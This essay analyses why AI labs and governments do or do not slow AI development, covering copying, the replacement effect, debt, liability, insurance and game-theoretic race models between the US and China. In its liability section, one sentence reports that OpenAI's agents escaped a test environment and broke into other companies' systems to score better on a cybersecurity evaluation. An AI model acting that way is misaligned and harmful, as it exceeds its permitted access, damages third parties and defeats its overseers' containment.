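A short lead can be enough for a company to recover its investment. *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights* (Jovanovic and Wang, 2025) starts from evidence that patents don't effectively protect most innovations, so innovators rely on the time before others catch up to recover what they spent. In Gan's model, labs stop competing for a head start if they all publish every result immediately, but if a copier arrives four months later, the leader still gets four months of sales first.

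Customers may also keep paying for the best model after cheaper ones have matched its predecessor. A writer for Interconnects AI, a newsletter about open models, still pays for the most intelligent model and argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible. In the invented example above, the lab with a four-month lead would make a profit after all if its model still earned $50 million a month for the rest of the year, because it would take in $1.2 billion against a cost of $1 billion.

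Copying might not have taken much revenue from the leaders until recently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, maintain that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They judge that by August 2026 two newer Chinese models could do many of the coding tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If they are right, the frontier's earlier progress despite copying is weak evidence about what happens when a copy is good enough to take the leader's customers.

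Leading labs compete with one another as well as with copiers. A lab that holds back a costly training run for fear of imitation risks losing customers to another frontier lab that goes ahead. In Choi and colleagues' terms, a strong first-mover advantage can outweigh the benefit of waiting.

None of these explanations rules out a slowing effect. Copying could have reduced investment at the frontier while other forces increased it by more, and nobody can observe how fast the labs would have moved if rivals couldn't have copied their work. A better test would compare similar projects that are easier and harder to copy. If copying discourages research, labs should spend relatively less on advances that a rival can learn from a model's answers, and more on advances that a rival can't learn that way, such as cheaper ways to run a model.

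## When do a company's own profits, debts and legal risks give it reason to hold back?

Rivals that copy a new product take part of the profit, which gives a company less reason to develop it. A company with a successful older product has a further reason to hold back, because the new product will take customers from the old one. Lawsuits and the cost of raising money can also slow a company, although debt can make it hurry.

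### A better product may add little profit

Suppose an established company, the incumbent, earns 100 a year from a product that has no competition, and could replace it with a better one that would earn 130. The switch is worth only 30 a year to the incumbent, because it already earns the other 100. A newcomer that took over the whole market with the better product would gain the full 130. If developing that product costs the equivalent of 50 a year, the newcomer would go ahead and the incumbent wouldn't.

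Arrow made this argument in the same 1962 paper in which he described the problem of copying, and Jean Tirole later named it the replacement effect. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out that it relies on the strong assumption that the incumbent is safe from competition, even from the new product, and so loses nothing by waiting.

Gilbert and Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. Suppose a newcomer's launch would cut the incumbent's profit from 100 to 40. The incumbent would earn 130 if it launched first, so launching first is worth 90 to it. The newcomer would have to compete with the old product and might earn only 60. If both bid for the patent on the new product, the incumbent would win, because one company selling both products earns more (130) than two companies that undercut each other earn together (100). Launching early to keep a rival out is called pre-emption.

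Which argument applies depends on how likely the incumbent thinks a rival is to launch. If that probability is *p*, holding back is worth 100(1 − *p*) + 40*p*, and launching adds 30 + 60*p* to that. With a development cost of 50, the incumbent launches only if *p* is above one third. It could therefore leave a promising product in the laboratory for years and then rush to release it when a rival appears.

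Gilbert explains that the pre-emption result reverses in Reinganum's model, where research may fail, if the new product makes the old one worthless. The incumbent then spends less on research than its challenger because it keeps earning its old profits until someone succeeds. If the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent may still spend more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

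Launching first must also keep the rival out, as a patent can. An AI company that releases a chatbot doesn't stop others from releasing their own. If the newcomer would enter anyway, and the incumbent would then earn 75 with the new product and 40 without it, launching would be worth only 35, less than it costs. But an incumbent can also keep selling the old product at a lower price to customers who won't pay for the new one. If selling both raised its profit from 130 to 155, launching would be worth 55 even to an incumbent with no rivals, so it would go ahead.

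### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google had already built a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Two weeks later, Google employees asked their executives whether the company had missed an opportunity. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, quoting a CNBC report, says Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google and that it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Gizmodo also contrasted Google with start-ups that had little to lose.

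The replacement effect also predicts this caution. Google's main business was web search, and 9to5Google (2022) noted that some people in the industry already thought AI chat could replace it by answering questions directly. But Google's executives said they feared that a chatbot would work badly and damage trust in the company's other products, whereas Arrow's incumbent hesitates because the new product would work well and make the old one redundant. Either fear makes a large company slower than a start-up, so the delay doesn't show which mattered more. The executives also had little reason to mention search revenue when explaining themselves to worried staff.

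Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. A simpler explanation than pre-emption is that waiting had protected Google's search business only while nobody else offered a good chatbot. Pre-emption in the strict sense can't explain the announcement, because it came too late to keep ChatGPT out of the market. Google's caution had also delayed the release more than the research, since Google had built the technology before deciding to hold it back.

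OpenAI and Anthropic have no search business to protect. They make their money from AI models, so a new model usually replaces their own previous model or a rival's.

### How each new model shortens the life of the last

Suppose the best AI model earns $500 million a month after running costs, and the others earn nothing. Two labs take turns releasing the best model, and each model costs $1 billion to develop. If a new model comes out every four months, each one earns $2 billion before the next replaces it, and the labs' joint profit is $3 billion a year. If a new model came out every six months, each would earn $3 billion and the joint profit would be $4 billion a year, because customers would spend the same amount but the labs would develop two models a year instead of three.

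Neither lab has a reason to keep to the slower schedule alone. A lab that releases its model two months early earns another $1 billion, all of which the other lab loses. Frequent releases can therefore lower the labs' combined profit even though each release is profitable for the lab that makes it. If the labs agreed to space out releases for this reason, it would look like collusion, and customers would wait longer for better models.

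The result reverses if faster progress attracts enough new spending. In the example, the four-month schedule would leave the labs better off if it increased customers' payments by more than $1 billion a year. That is plausible for a young industry. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier, according to a report on its IPO prospectus (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

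The best public estimate of a frontier model's earning life is for GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model from August to December 2025. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products in those four months and spent about $4 billion on the computing power to run them, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. At the same rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed to lead for about ten months to cover this, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

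The calculation depends on which research counts as GPT-5's. Some of the $5 billion probably helped with later models, and some earlier research certainly helped with GPT-5. Gross profit also leaves out salaries and marketing. After those costs, but before research spending, OpenAI roughly broke even on running its products, and a revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft probably turned that into a loss.

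Altman and Amodei have suggested that each model pays for itself and that companies lose money only because they are already building a more expensive successor. Dubach quotes an example in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. In it, a model costs $100 million in 2023 and earns $200 million in 2024, while the company spends $1 billion on the next model. That model earns $2 billion in 2025, while the company spends $10 billion on the one after. Each model earns twice what it cost, yet the company's annual loss grows from $100 million to $800 million and then to $8 billion.

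If AI companies work this way, a slowdown that covered all of them would be profitable immediately. The company in the example would turn its 2025 loss of $8 billion into a profit of $2 billion by skipping the next model. But if it alone skipped the model, that profit would last only until its rivals' new models came out, so each company has a reason to keep going.

More recent figures suggest that running a lab has become more profitable. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating loss shrank to $693 million in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, and that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, the first such surplus. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out costs such as paying staff in shares, reached 19 percent in the second quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the margin then fell to 11 percent in the third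 quarter, and links that quarter's slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. One quarter is weak evidence, and seasonal habits may have contributed, but a lab that slowed down alone would expect this kind of decline.

Profit margins also affect whether competition speeds up research or slows it down. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found that innovation at British companies followed an inverted U, rising as competition increased and then falling once competition was intense. They argue that evenly matched firms innovate more to escape competition, while firms that are behind innovate less because thin profits leave them less to gain from catching up. Frontier AI labs are close together and often overtake each other, so by this reasoning more competition between them would probably speed up research, though companies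 far behind the frontier might give up.

### The value of waiting before spending

A lab has to spend money on data centres and chips, and it can't easily recover that money if it builds too much. When an investment is irreversible and the future is uncertain, waiting has value because the investor can avoid a mistake by learning more first.

A company can gain more by waiting to build a data centre than by building it now, even when building now would be profitable on average. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will be worth $18 billion if demand for AI is strong or $4 billion if it is weak. The two are equally likely, and the company will know which is true within a year. Building now produces a data centre worth $11 billion on average, a gain of $1 billion. If the company waits, it will build only if demand is strong, so it has an even chance of gaining $8 billion and otherwise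 spends nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $4 billion on average, or about $3.6 billion today if the company discounts next year's money by 10 percent.

Competition reduces this value. The company in the example should build now if the chance that a rival will take the whole market during the year is above 72.5 percent. Competition can have a much stronger effect when a company can invest at any time. Hsu and Lambrecht, in *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, model an incumbent that doesn't know how much a challenger would have to spend to win a patent. Even a small chance that the challenger will win it first leads the incumbent to give up the value of waiting and invest as soon as doing so would leave it no worse off than losing the patent.

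A higher cost of capital, meaning the return that lenders and shareholders require, can also give a company reason to hold back. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and pays back $13 billion after three years. That $13 billion is worth about $10.3 billion today if investors require 8 percent a year, but only about $9.3 billion, less than the project costs, if they require 12 percent. A rise in interest rates, or a loss of confidence in AI, can therefore stop projects that seemed worthwhile a month earlier.

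The largest builders have chosen not to wait. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The same month, The Next Web reported that Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle, including leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning their operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover their investment. To continue at this rate, they must draw on savings or raise outside money, which makes their pace more sensitive to the cost of capital.

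Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it owns. Mowshowitz puts its cash in October at $131 billion. By its stock market debut in November, its prospectus listed $900.9 billion of committed infrastructure spending, according to a headline carried by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue. The company can keep these promises only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors supply the difference.

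### Debt can stop a lab or make it hurry

A lab that depends on new loans has to stop building when it can no longer get them. A fall in the price of AI shares could force it to stop even if its own research was going well. The pause would come from a shortage of money, and the lab would have no particular reason to use the time for safety work.

Existing debts can have the opposite effect. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion a year in rent and interest, and its products bring in $8 billion after running costs, so it has to find another $2 billion. It could cut its research budget, which would slow it down, or release its next model early, which would speed up deployment and leave less time for testing. It might also sell more access to the models it already has. Commitments to buy computing power therefore create pressure to sell AI, but pressure to improve it only to the extent that customers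 insist on the best model. A slowdown would cost the lab less if it could cancel its contracts or resell computing power it doesn't need.

Debt can also make shareholders careless. Imagine that a lab is worth 100 and owes 90, so its shares are worth 10. If it tests its new model for another year, it will still be worth 100. If it releases the model now, it has an even chance of being worth 150 or 30, which lowers its average value to 90. But the shareholders would have 60 if the release went well and would lose only their 10 if it went badly, because the lenders would bear the rest of the loss. Releasing now therefore raises the average value of the shares from 10 to 30. Lenders can anticipate this, and may ask for higher interest or the right to veto such a decision.

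Selling shares to the public avoids fixed repayments, but Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicted that public investors would want growing earnings and wider profit margins. A lab could widen its margins for a year or two by spending less on the next model, but it could hardly keep growing that way while its rivals improved. Axios reported in July 2026 that about 40 percent of the US stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so even many savers with no direct stake in a lab have a financial reason to dislike a slowdown.

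A lab with plenty of cash can afford a delay that protects its own assets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights. A stolen model could compete with the original, so the delay served the company's commercial interest as well as security. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue.

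### A firm weighs only the harm it might pay for

Legal liability restrains a company only to the extent that it expects to pay damages. That depends on whether victims can prove what caused the harm, whether the law covers it and whether the company has the money.

Bankruptcy caps what a company pays for the damage it causes. Suppose a lab that owns 50 can earn 10 by releasing a model that has a 5 percent chance of doing 1,000 of damage. The expected damage is 50, five times the profit, so the lab shouldn't release the model. But the lab can't pay more than about 50, whatever a court orders, so its expected payment is only 2.5 and it gains by releasing the model. Extra testing that cost 4 and halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by 25 but the lab's expected payment by only 1.25, so the lab wouldn't pay for it.

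The cap also limits what a well-designed liability rule can achieve. Choi and colleagues describe a payment that would lead firms to release at the right time, but any part of it that exceeds what a firm owns has no effect. For the same reason, the threat of lawsuits should restrain a rich company more than a poor one. Nolan reports that Anthropic aimed to go public at a market value of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Its owners could lose much of that after a serious accident even if no court awarded damages. But most of that value comes from expected future profits, which couldn't compensate victims if the accident destroyed them.

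In the European Union, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes, even if the company wasn't at fault. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that this rule comes from Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive doesn't cover money that a customer loses through the agent's mistakes.

The EU also dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over the gaps this left, including who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. That issue arose in practice in July 2026, when, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems to try to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. *Von der Leyen’s centrist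 allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament's centrist parties were split in October over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

The United States relies more on lawsuits under existing law. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Florida had sued OpenAI, that the chatbot company Character.AI had settled claims against it, and that courts had refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In October, eight more states announced suits against OpenAI, and private plaintiffs brought others. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the states' accusations resemble those Meta had just settled over teenagers' use of social media.

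These cases give labs a reason to be careful with consumer products, and they may delay some releases. They matter much less for research inside a lab or for disasters that haven't happened yet. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a broader plan by senators from both parties to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when those models are misused. The bankruptcy cap would only partly limit criminal penalties, since an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money.

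### Why insurers are backing away

Insurance could make a company pay for risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer that charges more for a dangerous model, or refuses to cover it without further tests, gives the company an immediate reason to slow down. This requires insurers that are willing to sell the coverage and can tell a safe lab from a careless one.

There are early signs that insurers are limiting their exposure. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies used to cover many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard US policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces content such as text, images or code. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. *Insurer Interest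 in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who had seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but it was too early to know how many policies would contain them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September.

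Insurers have trouble with AI because one fault can cause many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of losing 1 million dollars in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about 10 million dollars, and the chance of paying more than 20 million is less than one in 500. If all the businesses use the same AI model and a single fault would hit every one of them, the expected payment is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 1 billion dollars in the other. Premiums that comfortably cover independent losses would not cover that billion, and the insurer would go bankrupt. Lyons adds that insurers have little history of AI losses to help them estimate such risks.

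The problem is worst for the largest disasters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could pay.

Insurance exclusions can slow AI development in some ways and remove reasons to slow down in others. A business that can't insure itself against an AI model's mistakes may put off using it, which slows adoption and could reduce a lab's revenue. A lab without cover also has to bear more of its own losses, up to the point of bankruptcy. But no insurer charges it more for taking greater risks, and if a disaster would be bad enough to bankrupt it, the lab has no financial reason to care how much worse it could be.

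### Would owners stop to save themselves?

Some people argue that none of this matters much for the worst disasters, because the owners and managers of AI companies would be among the victims. Neither insurance nor bankruptcy would protect them from human extinction, so on this view they will stop before the danger becomes too great.

The argument is convincing if the danger is close to certain. If a board believed its next training run would almost certainly kill everyone, it would surely cancel the run, because its members would not be alive to use the profits. At lower risk, the decision depends on how much of the danger the company could remove by stopping.

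Suppose an owner counts the profit from continuing as a gain of 2 and losing everything in a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If the company is the only one building dangerous AI and continuing creates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 10, so the owner stops. Now suppose rivals would create a 9 percent chance anyway, and this company adds one percentage point. Stopping would reduce the owner's expected loss by only 1, which is less than the profit, so the owner continues. For the rest of the world, that percentage point is an expected loss of about 80 million lives. Self-preservation gives the owner a reason to consider only their own life, and they may also consider the lives of a few people they love. In Tan's model, where a rival is certain to continue, even self-preservation gives the owner no reason to stop.

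Amodei's position is close to the second case. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, and Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet Anthropic keeps building more capable models. EconoTimes quotes Amodei's view that "building it too fast is reckless" but that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. Someone who believes this doesn't expect stopping alone to make them safer. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

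A company's reason to hold back also depends on who owns it and whether they have any control. An investor with equal stakes in every frontier lab would gain nothing when one lab took customers from another, and would prefer the slower pace that maximises their joint profit. But such investors may have little say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its seven founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, although a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally chooses the majority of the board. The company also has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. This structure makes it harder for shareholders to punish the founders for slowing down, and for worried shareholders to make them slow down.

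Finally, people disagree about the danger, and those who fear it least are the last to stop. Suppose five labs face the same 30 percent risk of catastrophe, but their boards estimate it at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and each board would stop at an estimate above 25 percent. Three of the labs stop. The other two continue because they underestimated the risk, and if either is near the frontier, the most advanced AI keeps improving.

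## Why is a slowdown harder to agree between countries?

A government can pass a law that makes every lab on its territory slow down, including labs whose boards see little danger, but no authority can force the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to slow down. If one of them broke an agreement to do so, no court could make it comply. The other could respond only by speeding up too or by using sanctions, threats or sabotage.

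Countries may fear for their security if they fall behind in AI, so they have more at stake than companies, which lose customers. Governments can also hide research more easily, because they can classify a project and never release the result. Companies have to sell their products, and their staff move to rivals. This secrecy makes it harder for countries to sustain a slowdown that depends on each side seeing what the other is doing.

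Chatham House, a British policy institute, considers enforceable agreements currently politically untenable for both the United States and China. The United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. But governments, unlike companies, can offer concessions on other matters, such as tariffs, in exchange for restraint.

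### RAND's model of the decision to accelerate

The argument that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma starts from what each would gain by racing alone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this for RAND, a US research organisation. In the model, each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and it gets *A*. The other adopts the technology later and gets *B*.

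If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country also harms both by an amount *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second, so its gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c*, and in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is less.

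Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The payoffs to one country are then:

| Shared cost *c* | Both baseline | Both accelerate | Accelerate alone | Baseline while rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost *c* is 1 and a stag hunt when it is 3. Mutual racing is an equilibrium however large *c* is, because the model assumes that a second racing country adds no danger. If the second country added more than 2 to the shared cost in this example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was racing.

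Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost is 1, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and ordinary AI earns the countries the same at either pace. Suppose also that the countries follow a grim trigger strategy, in which both accelerate for good once either does. Keeping to the baseline is then worth 6 and speeding up first is worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, so restraint can last.

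In this example, restraint fails if the chance that AGI arrives within a round is above one half. A round can represent the time a rival takes to notice cheating and respond, so secrecy makes each round longer and raises that chance. The model keeps the chance constant, but it would also rise as AGI came closer. An agreement between countries might therefore hold for years and then collapse when AGI is near.

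Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might never catch up, so any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable in a close race.

### Sabotage between rivals

Countries can attack each other's projects as well as compete with them. A later RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated dealings and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repeated dealings have the opposite effect in Abraham and colleagues' model, where they let a country punish cheating. Root finds that cooperation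 could become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

Sabotage could slow the race but also widen the conflict, as in the wargame described earlier. A country that expects an attack also has reason to hide its work or finish it sooner. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

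### Why a worse disaster may not deter a race

In Tan's model, fear that a rival will deploy AGI first overrides the usual value of waiting before a risky, irreversible decision. Deploying AGI costs *I*. With probability *π*, the AGI is safe and is worth *V* to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Otherwise, both countries lose *D*.

Suppose *V* is 25, *I* is 10, *π* is 80 percent and *D* is 100. A country that deploys first expects 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10. If its rival deploys first, it expects −20, because the risk of disaster is the same but it has no chance of the prize. The country therefore deploys, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region".

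In this example, a country afraid of losing would deploy any AGI worth more than 12.5, but without a rival it would deploy only one worth more than 37.5. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the threshold without a rival would rise to 262.5, but the threshold for a country afraid of losing would stay at 12.5, because the disaster would hurt leader and follower equally. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter it.

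A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it gives its own AGI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it believes that deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. With the loss from a disaster set at 100, that reduction is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the country. It would therefore deploy first even if AGI had no value, and its incentive to race would grow with the severity of the disaster.

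An agreement to share the value of AGI would help. If the country that came second were sure to get 40 percent of that value, the first threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, the best level for the two countries together. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share when nobody could force it to.

If waiting led the rival to wait too, the country in the example would get 0 instead of −10. Tan rules this out because the countries are already in a race and each assumes its rival will accelerate. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries decide whether to start a race.

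### When a country would gain by pausing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that pausing work on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing.

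The leading country is ahead in capability by Δ (delta), and σ (sigma) measures uncertainty. If both countries race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>). A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*<sup>0.15/σ</sup>.

Suppose the countries are level, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.2. Racing alone multiplies a country's odds by about 2.1, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 67.9 percent. There are two comparisons to make:

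- **If the rival pauses,** pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). Pausing is better if *C* is above about 0.8.
- **If the rival races,** pausing is worth 0.321 − 0.102*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better if *C* is above about 2.2.

The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below 0.8 and a stag hunt if it is between 0.8 and 2.2. If *C* is above 2.2, each country pauses whatever the other does. With *W* at 1, a *C* of 1 means that disaster is as much worse than losing as losing is worse than winning. A government that considered disaster only slightly worse than losing would race, but one that considered it several times worse would pause even if its rival didn't.

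The next table shows how these thresholds change with the other values. In the last two rows, one country has a lead of 0.2, which gives it a 73 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Level countries | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Level, less uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
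| Level, smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Leader | 0 | 0.7 |
| Follower | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Less uncertainty encourages racing because extra speed is then more likely to decide who wins. Countries have more reason to pause if the winner's advantage is smaller, since they lose less by coming second. A country that is ahead will probably win anyway, so racing brings it more danger than advantage, while the follower needs to race to have a good chance. If *C* is between 0.7 and 1.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader's pause would then slow development only until the follower caught up.

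The pause in this model is also easier to accept than a real moratorium, because even if both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk and no loss from the delay. A ban that stopped everyone from building it would be harder to justify to a government that wanted it. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that holding US presidential elections every four years can lead the governing party to put short-term results ahead of the country's long-term interest.

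They concede that the scope for a moratorium seems limited at present, but argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how much of a lead any government would give up to reduce the danger.

### How likely must disaster be?

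*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a simpler example of how the danger can change the game. Building AI costs 1, and a country that builds it alone takes 10 from the other. With no danger, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that if anyone builds AI, there is a 50 percent chance that both countries are destroyed, a loss of 10 for each. Building alone is then worth −1, less than the 0 each gets if neither builds. But if the rival builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10, so the game is a stag hunt.

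With the same numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent. Above 90 percent, neither country would build AI whatever the other did. Grace invented the numbers and treated destruction as no worse than being robbed by a rival. If it were ten times worse, the game would become a stag hunt once the chance of destruction reached about 8 percent.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses similar reasoning to answer a commentator who had argued that deterrence could work only if disaster was much more than 50 percent likely. Its calculation leaves out the cost of building AI. If a disaster is *k* times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster is above 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, but only 10 percent if it is nine times as bad.

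This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a country whose rival has paused can't lose. But the worse losing would be, the more a country needs to trust its rival to pause. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −9, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If losing is worth −1, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause too. If losing is worth −5, that figure rises to 71 percent. Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent defeat could therefore prevent an agreement, even though it doesn't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

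Grace also describes a case in which a country should put all its effort into safety even though its rival is racing. Half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival, and making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe AI. A country in Tan's model can't do this, because the danger is the same whichever side deploys first.

Competition doesn't force countries to adopt every useful technology. Grace points out that, without an explicit agreement between them, many countries have avoided cloning people or editing the genes of babies. But neither technology promised a quick military advantage.

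### What the two governments have said and agreed

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This explains why the United States would race if China were racing, which is the best choice in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. It leaves open what the United States would do if China offered to stop. Grace observed in 2022 that if only fear of China kept the United States from slowing down, China would be in a good position to propose that both countries do so.

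China's public position is more favourable to cooperation. According to the Chinese account of talks in Washington in September, President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again urged cooperation on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

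But keeping AI under human control doesn't necessarily mean building it more slowly. Chatham House notes that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48 percent in 2025, to $98 billion. Abraham and colleagues, though, cite evidence that China is more focused on using AI widely, and the United States on building the most advanced models. If so, being first would be worth less to China, and restraint would be easier for it to accept.

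The two governments have talked repeatedly in 2026:

- **May:** Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.
- **September:** The countries held their first AI dialogue while Trump publicly rejected guardrails, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At the Washington summit they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described no major breakthroughs. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
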